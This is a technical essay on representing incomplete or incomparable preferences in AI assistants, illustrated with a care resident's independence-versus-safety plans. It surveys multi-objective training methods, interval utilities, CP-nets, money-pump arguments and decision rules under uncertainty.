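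Lu and Jiang explain part of this with a *covariance law*. After a small training step, the change in an objective is roughly proportional to the covariance between its reward and the combined score. This covariance measures whether the two tend to rise and fall together across the model's current answers.

For example, suppose accuracy and conciseness each have a weight of 0.5. Accuracy has a variance of 0.04, conciseness has a variance of 0.16, and their covariance is −0.06, because longer answers tend to be more accurate. The covariances with the combined score are then

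accuracy: 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × (−0.06) = −0.01

conciseness: 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × (−0.06) = 0.05.

Training makes the answers shorter and less accurate, although the developer gave both objectives the same weight.

Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. On MATH-500, a set of mathematical problems, accuracy under COVER fell by 0.101 from its peak and finished at 0.435, compared with a fall of 0.149 and a final accuracy of 0.358 under fixed weights. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, the pass rate fell by 0.090 instead of 0.141. COVER therefore reduces the interference but does not remove it, and the developer has to choose a target as well as the starting weights.

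#### Handling conflicts during training

Other methods change how the model responds when objectives conflict. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, use pairs of better and worse answers for each objective instead of reward models. At each step, their algorithm starts from the weighted average of the objectives' gradients (the directions of change for each objective). It then adds a correction to reduce conflict between them, limited by the user's weights so that it doesn't favour an objective she considers unimportant.

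They prove that any point the training converges to is *Pareto-critical*, meaning that no small change in the model's parameters would improve every objective at first order. It is also a critical point of the user's weighted loss. The correction can change the path and speed of training, but the user's weights still determine where it can converge.

*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets training temporarily sacrifice one objective if the others gain enough. Its method, PLC, calculates an advantage for each objective, which is how much better or worse than expected the latest choice was for that objective. If one advantage is negative and the others are strongly positive, PLC shrinks the negative one.

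Suppose a choice has an advantage of 2 for independence and −3 for safety, with equal weights. The ordinary weighted sum is −0.5, so training discourages the choice. With PLC's temperature set to 1, the safety penalty shrinks to about 24% of its size. The sum becomes 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.24 × 3, or about 0.64, so training encourages the choice. Tan and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that this reduction disappears as training settles. A developer may still hesitate to use PLC for safety, particularly if the model acts in the real world while learning.

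In their tests, however, harmlessness didn't suffer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with balanced weights, and another language model rated its answers:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 | 7.49 |
| GAPO, which adjusts conflicting gradients | 5.18 | 8.87 | 7.03 |
| RiC, which puts reward information in the prompt | 4.41 | 8.56 | 6.49 |
| Rewarded soups, which blends separately trained models | 4.03 | 8.33 | 6.18 |

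The average is a scalarisation with equal weights. PLC has a higher mean than the other three methods on both objectives, so it dominates them and ranks first of the four whatever the weights. It doesn't dominate every model in the study, because one of the two models trained on a single objective scored (5.79, 8.47), slightly higher than PLC on helpfulness and lower on harmlessness. Individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 around PLC's average, so the 0.46 gap between PLC and GAPO is small compared with the differences between answers.

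#### Choosing the trade-off later

Training a new model for every set of weights takes a lot of computation. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that takes the desired weights at the start of its prompt. For ten sets of weights and three objectives, the standard method would need ten models and rewarded soups would need three. The paper reports that one workstation graphics card is enough to fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters.

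They also illustrate the weakness of weighted sums in a toy environment where an agent can fish or gather wood. They trained separate agents with weights from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.1, but one objective dominated the results. Their single agent, which is rewarded for matching the user's numbers as well as for a high weighted sum, came much closer to the requested balances. The added reward can lead the agent to compromise where a weighted sum alone would favour an extreme. The user still has to supply numbers that add up to 1.

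*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) replaces weights with constraints. The algorithm maximises one main objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. For example, a developer could require a minimum level of harmlessness and then make the model as helpful as possible. The developer doesn't have to state how much helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth, but still has to choose the main objective and set the thresholds for the others.

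A developer can also prepare a small set of models. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm, PALM, that builds a *portfolio* of policies containing a nearly optimal one for every set of weights. PALM lays a grid over the possible weights, trains a new policy only where the existing ones might not be good enough, and then removes redundant policies. This saves training because a policy that is best for one set of weights is often nearly best for similar ones.

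They prove that the portfolio contains at most

d × (2 + (6/μ) × log(1/α))^(d−1)

policies for d objectives, where smaller values of μ and α mean a closer approximation. With μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, each user's best option is within 20% of the optimum plus a fixed allowance. The limit is then 556 policies for two objectives and about 232,000 for three. These are worst-case figures, and in the experiments the search trained far fewer policies than the grid contained. PALM's portfolios also generally came closer to the optimum than equally large ones with evenly spaced or random weights.

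For the care plans, a portfolio of I+ and S+ is optimal for every set of weights. It leaves out C, which doesn't maximize any weighted sum, so a resident who would have chosen that compromise never sees it. Kim and colleagues recommend portfolios partly because people often can't predict what a set of weights will do. For example, someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may not like the model that weights of 0.75 and 0.25 produce. Comparing finished models helps with that problem, but only if the portfolio includes the options people would want.

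#### Whether any of these methods keeps the gap

None of these methods trains a model to treat two answers as unranked. Fixed weights and thresholds settle the trade-off before training, while prompts and portfolios leave it to the user. Leaving it to the user lets different people choose differently and change their minds, but once a user has chosen, the model acts on one set of weights and treats the answers as ranked.

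Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent that leaves the choice open for longer. It learns a set of undominated policies, selects one and observes how the user reacts. If she seems displeased, it apologises, revises its model of her preferences and switches to a policy that fits the new model. This works well if she has a preferred balance that the agent doesn't yet know. If she has a real gap between I+ and S+, she may miss her safety under one and her independence under the other, and the agent could apologise and switch indefinitely.

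## Interval-valued utilities and conditional preference networks

A vector needs a separate score for every value. An *interval-valued utility* needs only two numbers for each option, a lower one (ℓ) and an upper one (h), however many values lie behind them. The resident might say, for example, that plan I is worth somewhere between 5 and 6 out of 10. There are two main rules for comparing intervals:

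- *Strict rule*: A is better than B if ℓ(A) > h(B), so A's whole interval lies above B's. Options with overlapping intervals are unranked.
- *Endpoint rule*: A is at least as good as B if ℓ(A) ≥ ℓ(B) and h(A) ≥ h(B). Options with identical intervals are equally good, and two options are unranked only if one interval lies strictly inside the other.

### Semiorders and interval orders

The strict rule comes from work on perception. In 1956 Duncan Luce wanted to model people who can't notice small differences. Suppose the resident likes her room warm but notices only differences of more than half a degree. She has no preference between 20 and 20.4 degrees, or between 20.4 and 20.8, but she prefers 20.8 to 20. A single utility can't represent this, because the two ties would make 20 and 20.8 equally good. The strict rule gets all three comparisons right if each temperature t has the interval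 from t to t + 0.5.

Luce named this kind of ranking a *semiorder*, although *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) traces it to Wiener in 1915. In a semiorder, all intervals have the same width. Peter Fishburn's 1970 *interval orders* allow different widths, so the resident could be more sensitive at some temperatures than at others. A designer may also want similar temperatures to have similar intervals, and *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) gives exact conditions under which both ends of the intervals can vary continuously.

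Neither kind of order can represent the resident's preferences between the care plans. She ranks I+ above I and S+ above S, but doesn't rank either independence plan against either safety plan. Under the strict rule, her two preferences require ℓ(I+) > h(I) and ℓ(S+) > h(S). There are two cases:

- If h(I) ≥ h(S), then ℓ(I+) > h(I) ≥ h(S), so I+ ranks above S.
- If h(S) ≥ h(I), then ℓ(S+) > h(S) ≥ h(I), so S+ ranks above I.

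Either way, the strict rule ranks a pair that she doesn't. Fishburn and Mirkin independently proved that, for a finite set of options, intervals can represent any transitive strict preference that doesn't contain two separate pairs like these.

Intervals can represent one improved plan on its own. With I at [1, 2], I+ at [3, 4] and S at [1.5, 3.5], the strict rule ranks I+ above I and leaves S unranked against both. But S+ then has to start above 3.5 to rank above S, which also puts it above I. Semiorders fail even without S+. If there is a third independence plan, I++ (10,3), and S is unranked against all three, the interval for S has to overlap those for I and I++. It must therefore be wider than the interval for I+, which lies between them, and a semiorder doesn't allow that.

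### The care plans with a range of weights

Suppose the resident can say only that the weight on independence, w, is between 0.4 and 0.6. Plan I scores 3 + 5w and plan S scores 8 − 5w, so both get the interval [5, 6]. Plan I+ scores 3 + 6w and S+ scores 9 − 6w, so both get [5.4, 6.6]. The two rules then give different results from a direct check of every weight in the range:

| Pair | Strict rule | Endpoint rule | Every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 |
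|---|---|---|---|
| I+ and I | unranked | I+ better | I+ better |
| S+ and S | unranked | S+ better | S+ better |
| I and S | unranked | equally good | unranked |
| I+ and S+ | unranked | equally good | unranked |
| I+ and S | unranked | I+ better | unranked |
| S+ and I | unranked | S+ better | unranked |

All four intervals overlap, so the strict rule omits the preference for I+ over I, even though I+ scores at least 0.4 more than I at every weight. The endpoint rule includes that preference but also ranks I+ above S, which is wrong at w = 0.4, where I+ scores 5.4 and S scores 6. The endpoint rule ranks every pair here, so it removes the resident's preferential gap.

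The errors arise because an interval records how high and how low a plan's value can go, but not which weights produce those values. Plans I and S both range from 5 to 6, but I is at 6 when S is at 5 and at 5 when S is at 6. A set of utility functions, as in a multi-utility representation, keeps this information. It takes very little extra storage in this example because each plan's value changes linearly with w, so the assistant needs only the two scores for each plan and the two extreme weights.

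The strict rule can miss true preferences but never adds a false one, because if A's lowest value is above B's highest, A is better at every weight. The endpoint rule can add false preferences but never misses a true one, because if A is at least as good as B at every weight, its lowest and highest values are at least as high as B's.

A designer could make the endpoint rule work by using the independence score as the lower number and the safety score plus 10 as the upper number. The plans become I [8, 13], I+ [9, 13], S [3, 18] and S+ [3, 19], and the endpoint rule ranks them exactly as Pareto dominance does. But these intervals are just vectors written in interval notation, and [3, 18] gives no information about the range of values that plan S might have.

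### Intervals from ambiguous evidence

*An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (Denœux and Shenoy, 2019) derives interval utilities from axioms. Ordinary probability theory divides a total of 1 among single possibilities. Dempster–Shafer theory can also assign part of the total, called *mass*, to a set of possibilities when the evidence doesn't show how to divide it among them.

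One of their examples is an urn with n balls. Exactly one is red, and the others are blue, green, orange, white or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone names a colour, draws a ball and wins $100 if the colours match. Red has a mass of 1/n, and the set of the other five colours has the remaining (n−1)/n. A bet on blue therefore has a mass of 1/n on losing and (n−1)/n on either winning or losing, with no indication which.

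The theory has six axioms, most of them adapted from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory:

1. The person has a complete and transitive ranking of certain outcomes.
2. A lottery whose prizes are other lotteries is as good as the simple lottery that the theory's rules for combining evidence produce from it.
3. Any set of outcomes, with no information about which one will happen, is as good as some *reference lottery* between the best and worst outcomes. This lottery puts mass *b* on the best, mass *v* on the worst, and leaves the rest undivided. For a single outcome, nothing is left undivided.
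4. Preferences between lotteries are transitive but may be incomplete.
5. Replacing a set of outcomes with its reference lottery makes a lottery neither better nor worse.
6. One reference lottery is at least as good as another exactly when *b* is at least as high and *v* is at least as low.

From these axioms, Denœux and Shenoy prove that each lottery L has the interval utility

[Σ m(a)·b(a), 1 − Σ m(a)·v(a)],

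where the sums run over all sets of outcomes a, m(a) is the mass on a, and b(a) and v(a) come from its reference lottery. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when both ends of its interval are at least as high. This is the endpoint rule. Denœux and Shenoy also consider the strict rule but call it "too strict", because it would leave more lotteries unranked.

To find the interval for "win or lose, with no indication which", an interviewer can offer the person a known chance of $100 instead and vary it. Suppose she prefers the unknown bet when the known chance is 10% or less, prefers the known chance when it is 15% or more, and can't decide in between. The interval is then [0.1, 0.15]. A bet on red has a utility of exactly 1/n, and a bet on blue has (n−1)/n × [0.1, 0.15]:

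| Balls in the urn | Red | Blue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.143 | [0.086, 0.129] | red better |
| 9 | 0.111 | [0.089, 0.133] | unranked |
| 12 | 0.083 | [0.092, 0.138] | blue better |

In earlier informal experiments, everyone chose red when there were up to seven balls, and several people chose another colour when there were eight or more. These numbers fit that pattern, but Denœux and Shenoy point out that the participants had no option to say they were unable to choose. The experiments are therefore no evidence for or against incomparability.

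The theory also allows a well-known pattern of choices that expected utility rules out. In Daniel Ellsberg's urn, 30 of the 90 balls are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In Denœux and Shenoy's theory, anyone who values a bet with a completely unknown chance of winning below a bet with an even chance makes both choices.

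### Ambiguity is not a conflict of values

The first axiom largely prevents the theory from representing incommensurable values, because it requires a complete ranking of outcomes that are certain. If the results of plans I and S are certain, each plan gets a single number, so either one ranks higher or they tie. Intervals appear only when the evidence is ambiguous. The review *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) likewise attributes incomparability to "lack of information".

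If a designer tries to include value conflict by treating the correct weight as an unknown fact, Denœux and Shenoy's theory produces the same errors as the endpoint rule in the worked example. Suppose w is known only to be 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. Plans I and S then have the same three possible scores: 5, 5.5 and 6. Denœux and Shenoy assume that two acts are equally good if they lead to the same beliefs about outcomes, so I and S count as equally good. A seventh, optional axiom compares sets of outcomes only by their best and worst members, which makes I+ at least as good as S.

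This result is easier to defend if there is a correct weight and the resident doesn't know it. Denœux describes a theorem by Arrow and Hurwicz showing that, under four axioms and some regularity assumptions, choices under complete ignorance depend only on each act's best and worst results. Losing track of which weight produces which value would then do no harm. But if she has a real preferential gap, there is no unknown weight, and a slight improvement to plan I gives her no reason to prefer it to S.

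### When intervals are still useful

Intervals are often easier to obtain than exact utilities because a person can say which chances are clearly too low and which are clearly high enough without inventing a precise number in between. The full theory can still require many such questions, since it uses up to 2^(r+1) − r − 4 numbers for r outcomes, or 2,034 for ten outcomes. The optional axiom reduces this to r² − 2, or 98, and assuming the same attitude to ambiguity throughout reduces it to r, or 10.

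They also help check whether a recommendation is robust. The compromise plan T (7,7) scores 7 at every weight, and no other plan in the table scores more than 6.6. The strict rule therefore ranks T first, and the assistant can recommend it without asking the resident for a more precise weight.

Intervals can also save computation when there are many plans. An assistant can accept every preference that the strict rule gives, since those hold at every weight, and reject every preference that the endpoint rule doesn't give. It then needs to check the full set of weights only for the remaining pairs.

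### Conditional preference networks

Interval-valued utilities use numbers, but people often express preferences as conditions, such as "If we're having fish, I'd rather have vegetable soup." A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, builds a ranking from such statements. Researchers introduced CP-nets in 1999, and *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) sets out the theory in full.

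A CP-net has a finite set of variables, each with a finite set of values. An arrow from one variable, the *parent*, to another means that the parent's value can affect which values of the other variable the person prefers. Each variable has a table that ranks its values for every combination of its parents' values. Every ranking applies *ceteris paribus*, with all other variables held fixed.

Suppose the care assistant plans the resident's dinner, using one of Boutilier and colleagues' examples:

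| Variable | Parent | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | none | meat over fish |
| Soup | main course | with meat, fish soup over vegetable soup; with fish, vegetable soup over fish soup |
| Wine | soup | with fish soup, white over red; with vegetable soup, red over white |

There are eight possible dinners. One dinner is better than another if a chain of *improving flips* leads to it from the worse one. Each flip changes one variable to a value that its table prefers. The network ranks the dinners as follows, from best to worst:

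1. meat, fish soup, white wine
2. meat, fish soup, red wine
3. meat, vegetable soup, red wine
4. meat, vegetable soup, white wine; or fish, vegetable soup, red wine
5. fish, vegetable soup, white wine
6. fish, fish soup, white wine
7. fish, fish soup, red wine

The network ranks 27 of the 28 pairs of dinners. The exception is the pair in fourth place, where one dinner has the wrong soup and the wrong wine and the other has the wrong main course. The network gives the main course priority over either the soup or the wine alone, but it doesn't determine whether one important fault is worse than two minor ones.

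Here "unranked" means that some complete rankings consistent with the statements put one dinner above the other, and some do the reverse. The resident may well have a preference that she hasn't mentioned. A CP-net doesn't distinguish between her having no preference and her having one the assistant doesn't know, so the assistant can't tell from the network whether another question would help.

The care plans need only a network with two variables, independence and safety, and no arrows between them. If more of each is better, the network ranks I+ above I and S+ above S and leaves the other pairs unranked, as Pareto dominance does. But it can't express that T (7,7) is better than I (8,3), because each of its statements compares outcomes that differ in only one variable.

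Stating indifference can make a network contradict itself. Suppose the resident doesn't mind whether her keys are in the hall or the kitchen, but wants the spare set in the same place, and the table for the keys ranks the two rooms equally. Having both sets in the hall is better than having the keys in the hall and the spare set in the kitchen, which is as good as having both in the kitchen. Having both in the kitchen is better than having the keys in the kitchen and the spare set in the hall, which is as good as having both in the hall. Having both in the hall is therefore better than itself. Boutilier and colleagues suggest merging the two variables into one or letting each depend on the other.

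Some researchers have used CP-nets for moral judgments. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) includes a small network for judging whether someone may cut in line at an airport. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (2018) describes an agent with one network for its user's preferences and another for ethical priorities. The agent follows the preferences if the distance between the two networks is below a threshold, and otherwise looks for a compromise. Someone has to set the threshold, which determines how far the preferences it follows may depart from the ethical priorities.

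#### The cost of comparing options

CP-nets can be very compact. Twenty two-valued variables give over a million outcomes, but if no variable has more than two parents, the tables need at most 80 rows. Finding the best outcome is also quick if the arrows form no cycles, because the assistant can go through the variables from parents to children and pick the best value for each. If only fish is left, it picks vegetable soup and then red wine.

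Comparing two given outcomes can be much harder, because the order of the flips matters. Suppose the assistant has to determine whether meat, vegetable soup and red wine is better than fish, fish soup and red wine. If it changes the main course first, it cannot continue, because changing the soup would then make the dinner worse. If it changes the soup first and then the main course, both flips are improvements. In larger networks, the search may have to try many orders.

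For two-valued variables, the difficulty depends on the arrows:

| Shape of the network | Testing whether one outcome is better |
|---|---|
| Tree, with at most one parent per variable | time grows with the square of the number of variables |
| No loops even if the arrows' directions are ignored, and few parents per variable | polynomial time |
| At most one directed path between any two variables | NP-complete |
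| Cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete |

Boutilier and colleagues proved the first three results, partly by adapting earlier work on planning. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues proved the last one in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (2014). They also showed that checking whether a network with cycles ranks some outcome above itself is just as hard. But ruling out cycles would exclude some ordinary preferences. In their example, a diner prefers red wine if the meal is meat and white if it is fish, and also prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white. These preferences are consistent, but no network without cycles can express them.

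Better algorithms help in many cases. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) splits a comparison in a network without cycles into smaller ones and can sometimes answer after a single check. An assistant may also be able to avoid the hard question, because in a network without cycles it can quickly find, for any two outcomes, at least one order that doesn't contradict the statements, and so sort a whole list consistently. This is enough for suggesting dinners, but the list may put one option above another when the resident's statements don't rank them, and its order alone doesn't show that the resident never expressed that preference.

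## Whether incomplete preferences can be exploited

An assistant that leaves some plans unranked still has to act, and a series of choices that each look reasonable may leave the resident worse off. Suppose it has arranged plan I+ (9,3) for her, and a care company offers plan S (3,8) instead. Neither is better, so the assistant accepts. The company then offers plan I (8,3) in place of S, and the assistant accepts for the same reason. The resident now has less independence than she started with and no more safety.

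Such a series of trades is a *money pump*, because a trader could collect a small payment each round. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that certain preferences are irrational. If the argument works against preferential gaps, designers have a reason to avoid representations that leave options unranked.

### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

The two swaps don't prove much by themselves, as Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts. The assistant's preferences permit each swap but don't require either. It might stop at S, in which case the company has only exchanged one plan for another. Gustafsson therefore looks for a pump that the agent is rationally required to go along with. He starts by asking which of the two swaps was the mistake, and relies on four premises:

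- *Unexploitability*: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. If the assistant knew about both offers from the start, making both swaps was irrational.
- *Rational decomposition*: if a series of choices is irrational but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices is irrational.
- *Decision-tree separability*: what is rational at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. I+ is no longer available when the assistant chooses between S and I, so choosing I can't be irrational.
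- *Future-choice independence*: whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact do later.

Together they imply that the first swap was the mistake, even if the assistant would have gone on to keep S. A rational assistant therefore takes the precaution of refusing it. This stops the simple pump, but Gustafsson builds a longer one that turns the precaution against the agent. Suppose the assistant starts with plan I++ (10,3) and knows that it will get up to four offers, which end as soon as it accepts one:

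| Offer | If it accepts | If it declines |
|---|---|---|
| First | I+ (9,3) | second offer |
| Second | I (8,3) | third offer |
| Third | S+ (3,9) | fourth offer |
| Fourth | S (3,8) | it keeps I++ |

The assistant reasons backward from the end:

1. At the fourth offer, S and I++ are unranked, so it might choose either.
2. Declining the third offer could therefore lead to S, which is worse than S+, and can't lead to anything better than S+. As a precaution, it would accept S+.
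3. The second offer is then a choice between I and S+, which are unranked, so it might choose either.
4. Declining the first offer could therefore lead to I, which is worse than I+, and can't lead to anything better than I+. So it accepts I+.

The agent ends with I+, although it could have kept I++ by declining every offer. Gustafsson concludes that incomplete preferences are irrational. He also assumes that whether an agent is rational can't depend on which offers it happens to receive, so the objection that nobody will ever make these four offers doesn't defeat his argument.

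### Refusing anything worse than an option turned down earlier

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) answers with a rule that an agent never chooses anything it considers worse than an option it has already turned down. This rule conflicts with separability. After swapping I+ for S, the assistant can't take I, which it considers worse than I+, so it keeps S. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred I to S.

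The rule also stops the longer pump. An assistant that declines I+ at the first offer can't take I at the second. If it also declines S+, it can't take S at the fourth offer, so it keeps I++. Declining the first offer can therefore lead only to S+ or I++. Neither is worse than I+, and I++ is better, so the assistant now declines I+ as a result of the same precaution that previously led it to accept.

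Thornley shows that an agent that follows the rule never has to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. It prefers B to C, but the rule excludes B because B is worse than A. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Everything the agent could get by turning down A was therefore worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken A. The proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

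He also disputes a broader claim, common in AI safety, that "coherence theorems" show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility risks choosing a dominated strategy. He finds that none of the theorems people cite states this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention exploitation. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes complete preferences. He adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so they don't apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

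In his book, Gustafsson considers a similar defence, in which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. He agrees that this would block his argument if rationality required it, but he denies that rationality does. The assistant's only reason for not planning to take S was that it could have had S+. By the fourth offer S+ is gone, so he sees nothing irrational in taking S.

He may be right about that, but a designer only needs an assistant that doesn't take S, whether or not taking it is irrational, and she can build one without changing its preferences. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. Even if separability is a sound principle of rationality, an agent that ignores it here gives up nothing it wants.

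In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves a more general result. Under his rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, the agent may choose any currently acceptable plan that no other plan beat at an earlier point. He shows that the agent then never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even where its preferences would have permitted it to. It is enough that the preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, so they need not be transitive.

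Petersen extends the result to uncertain outcomes. He also shows that an agent can look ahead carefully and still choose a dominated plan if it ignores which plans were beaten earlier. To avoid this, the agent's choices have to depend on its history.

### What the agent has to remember

An assistant that looks only at the plans currently available can't follow Thornley's rule, because the rule requires it to remember plans it has rejected. But it can forget any rejected plan that is worse than another rejected plan, since anything worse than the forgotten plan is also worse than the other one. If it compares plans by Pareto dominance on two scores, each a whole number from 0 to 10, it never needs to store more than 11 plans.

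Losing the memory of earlier choices is a greater danger. If one assistant swaps I+ for S on the day shift, and a different assistant on the night shift can't read the first one's log, the second may swap S for I, and neither will have broken the rule.

The rule can also fail when the options change unexpectedly. Suppose the assistant gives up I+ for S, but S then becomes unavailable and it has to choose between I and an even worse plan, (7,3). The rule excludes both because they are worse than I+, although the assistant should obviously take I. Thornley rules out such cases by assuming that the agent knows which offers are coming. They are a weak argument for completeness, since an agent with complete preferences can also regret a choice when unexpected options appear.

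### Acting as if preferences were complete

Another worry is that, after enough choices, the rule might make the assistant behave like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen calls this *trammelling*. For example, once the assistant has given up I+ for S, it will always choose S over I, as if it preferred S.

He argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows what choices it may face. At the start, the agent is free to adopt either a plan that leads to I+ or one that leads to S, and its later choices only carry out that plan. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, anyone can predict that it will end up there, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water.

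If unexpected options appear, some trammelling can occur, as when plan I becomes available after the assistant has turned down I+. Petersen proves a limit on this trammelling. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can rank any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. However many choices the agent faces, its choice will stay open between at least as many options as there are groups. The four care plans form two groups, the independence plans and the safety plans, so a choice between I+ and S+ stays open.

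The condition is demanding, though. If we add a plan (3,3), which is worse than both I and S, the theorem no longer applies, because the new plan can't belong to both groups. Another of Petersen's results doesn't need groups and still covers I+ and S+. Under this result, the choice stays open among options that are unranked against each other if no option is better than any of them.

In the comments on Petersen's post, John Wentworth objects that the rule completes the preferences at the start, because the agent picks a plan and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that the set of acceptable plans hasn't shrunk, and that an agent given the same options again might choose differently. Both descriptions are accurate, but Wentworth's matters more to someone who is affected by only one run of the system. If the resident wants the choice between independence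 and safety to still be open next month, it doesn't help her that the assistant could have picked a different plan today.

### Committees that veto trades

An earlier post, *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019), defended incomplete preferences. It described an agent with such preferences as a committee of *subagents*, each with its own utility function, which accepts a trade only if no member loses by it. The care assistant's committee would have one member for independence and one for safety. If the assistant holds I+ and is offered S, the safety member favors the trade but the independence member vetoes it, so the assistant never makes the pump's first trade. Wentworth argued that a committee like this can represent any preferences without cycles. The agent doesn't have to remember what it turned down, because it keeps what it has.

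Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, withdraw this defence. They argue that such a committee wastes opportunities and would do better to complete its preferences. Suppose the assistant starts with I or S, each with probability one half. If it starts with I, it gets an offer of S, and if it starts with S, it gets an offer of I+. The results are:

| | Ends with I | Ends with S | Ends with I+ |
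|---|---|---|---|
| Committee vetoes both trades | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Members agree in advance to allow both | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The agreement leaves the chance of S unchanged and replaces I with I+, so the independence member gains and the safety member loses nothing. If the offer of S came only 40% of the time, the members could accept I+ with probability 0.4 and again leave the chance of S unchanged. Wentworth and Lorell claim that such a gain is available whenever preferences show the small-improvement pattern, as they do for I, I+ and S. They conclude that an agent that avoids dominated strategies will end up maximising a utility function.

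They present this as an intuitive sketch and list several weak points. One is that the members ignore future offers when they vote on a trade but consider them when they sign the agreement.

Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that the veto causes the waste, not the gaps in the agent's preferences. An agent that follows his rule and looks ahead makes the gain in pumps like the one in that post, and its preferences remain incomplete. The example above supports him if the assistant compares whole plans before it starts. Allowing both trades has a higher expected value than vetoing both, whatever the weight on independence, so the assistant won't veto both. But it could also accept only the offer of S and always end with S. Allowing both trades isn't better than that, because S and I+ are unranked. The assistant can therefore avoid the waste without ranking S against I+.

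### When the outcome is uncertain

Gaps cause a separate problem when chance decides which plan the resident gets. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, discusses preferences with the same pattern. His puzzle, which philosophers call *opaque sweetening*, takes this form with the care plans:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain toss | I (8,3) | S (3,8) |
| Improved toss | S+ (3,9) | I+ (9,3) |

The choice was between I and S+ if the coin lands heads, and between S and I+ if it lands tails. Neither pair is ranked. But with weight w on independence, the plain toss has an expected value of ½(3 + 5w) + ½(8 − 5w) = 5.5, and the improved toss has ½(9 − 6w) + ½(3 + 6w) = 6, so the improved toss is better at every weight.

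Hare recommends taking the improved toss. His rule, *prospectism*, permits an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one way of completing the agent's preferences. No completion favours the plain toss, so the rule excludes it. Taking the improved toss is clearly right if the resident has a correct weight that she doesn't know, and it also follows from a multi-utility representation.

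*Stochastic dominance* gives the same answer without using expected values. The plain toss gives an even chance of I or S, and the improved toss gives an even chance of I+ or S+. The improved toss replaces each possible result with a better one of the same probability, and it seems irrelevant which side of the coin leads to which result. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) defends this principle against *statewise maximality*, which permits an option if no alternative turns out better in any state.

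Statewise maximality permits either toss. The resident knows that once the coin has landed, whichever way it falls, she will have no preference between what the two tosses gave, so she can reasonably ask why she should have one beforehand. But she would be reacting to different facts in the two cases, and before the toss she has only the probabilities to go on. The second argument seems better when, as here, the improved toss also has higher expected scores for both independence and safety.

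Expected value and stochastic dominance disagree about other choices. The improved toss has higher expected scores than the compromise plan C (5,5) on both measures. But the resident may prefer neither I+ nor S+ to C, in which case stochastic dominance doesn't rank the toss above C. An agent that goes by expected value would then prefer the toss to C even though it prefers neither of the toss's possible results to C.

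*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) treats this as a mistake. Under its *negative dominance* axiom, one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. The paper proves that this axiom conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, and it proposes giving up independence. *Hard Choices Made Harder* starts from Hare's puzzle and proves that no decision theory for such preferences can satisfy all of a handful of plausible conditions either, so a designer can't expect to find a rule without some unwelcome consequence.

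Prospectism also faces a money-pump objection, raised by Peterson (2015) in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) proposes a refined rule meant to be immune to it. A coin can be used to pump an agent with gaps in its preferences. Suppose the assistant chooses the improved toss, and after the coin lands the company offers to swap S+ for I or I+ for S. Each swap is between unranked plans, so the assistant might accept either. If it would accept both, it has in effect turned the improved toss back into the plain one.

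Thornley's rule doesn't prevent this, because on heads the assistant hasn't turned down anything better than I. To avoid this, the assistant has to decide before the toss what it will do in each case, reject the plan of swapping in both, and keep to its decision. To do that after heads, it must remember what it planned to do after tails.

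## What an AI system should do when options are incomparable

A rule against money pumps excludes some series of choices but doesn't determine which plan to pick. After discarding I and S, the assistant still has to arrange either I+ (9,3) or S+ (3,9) for a resident who doesn't rank one above the other. It can ask her, keep the current plan, choose at random, or apply a secondary rule such as taking the cheaper plan.

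### Four responses and how they fail

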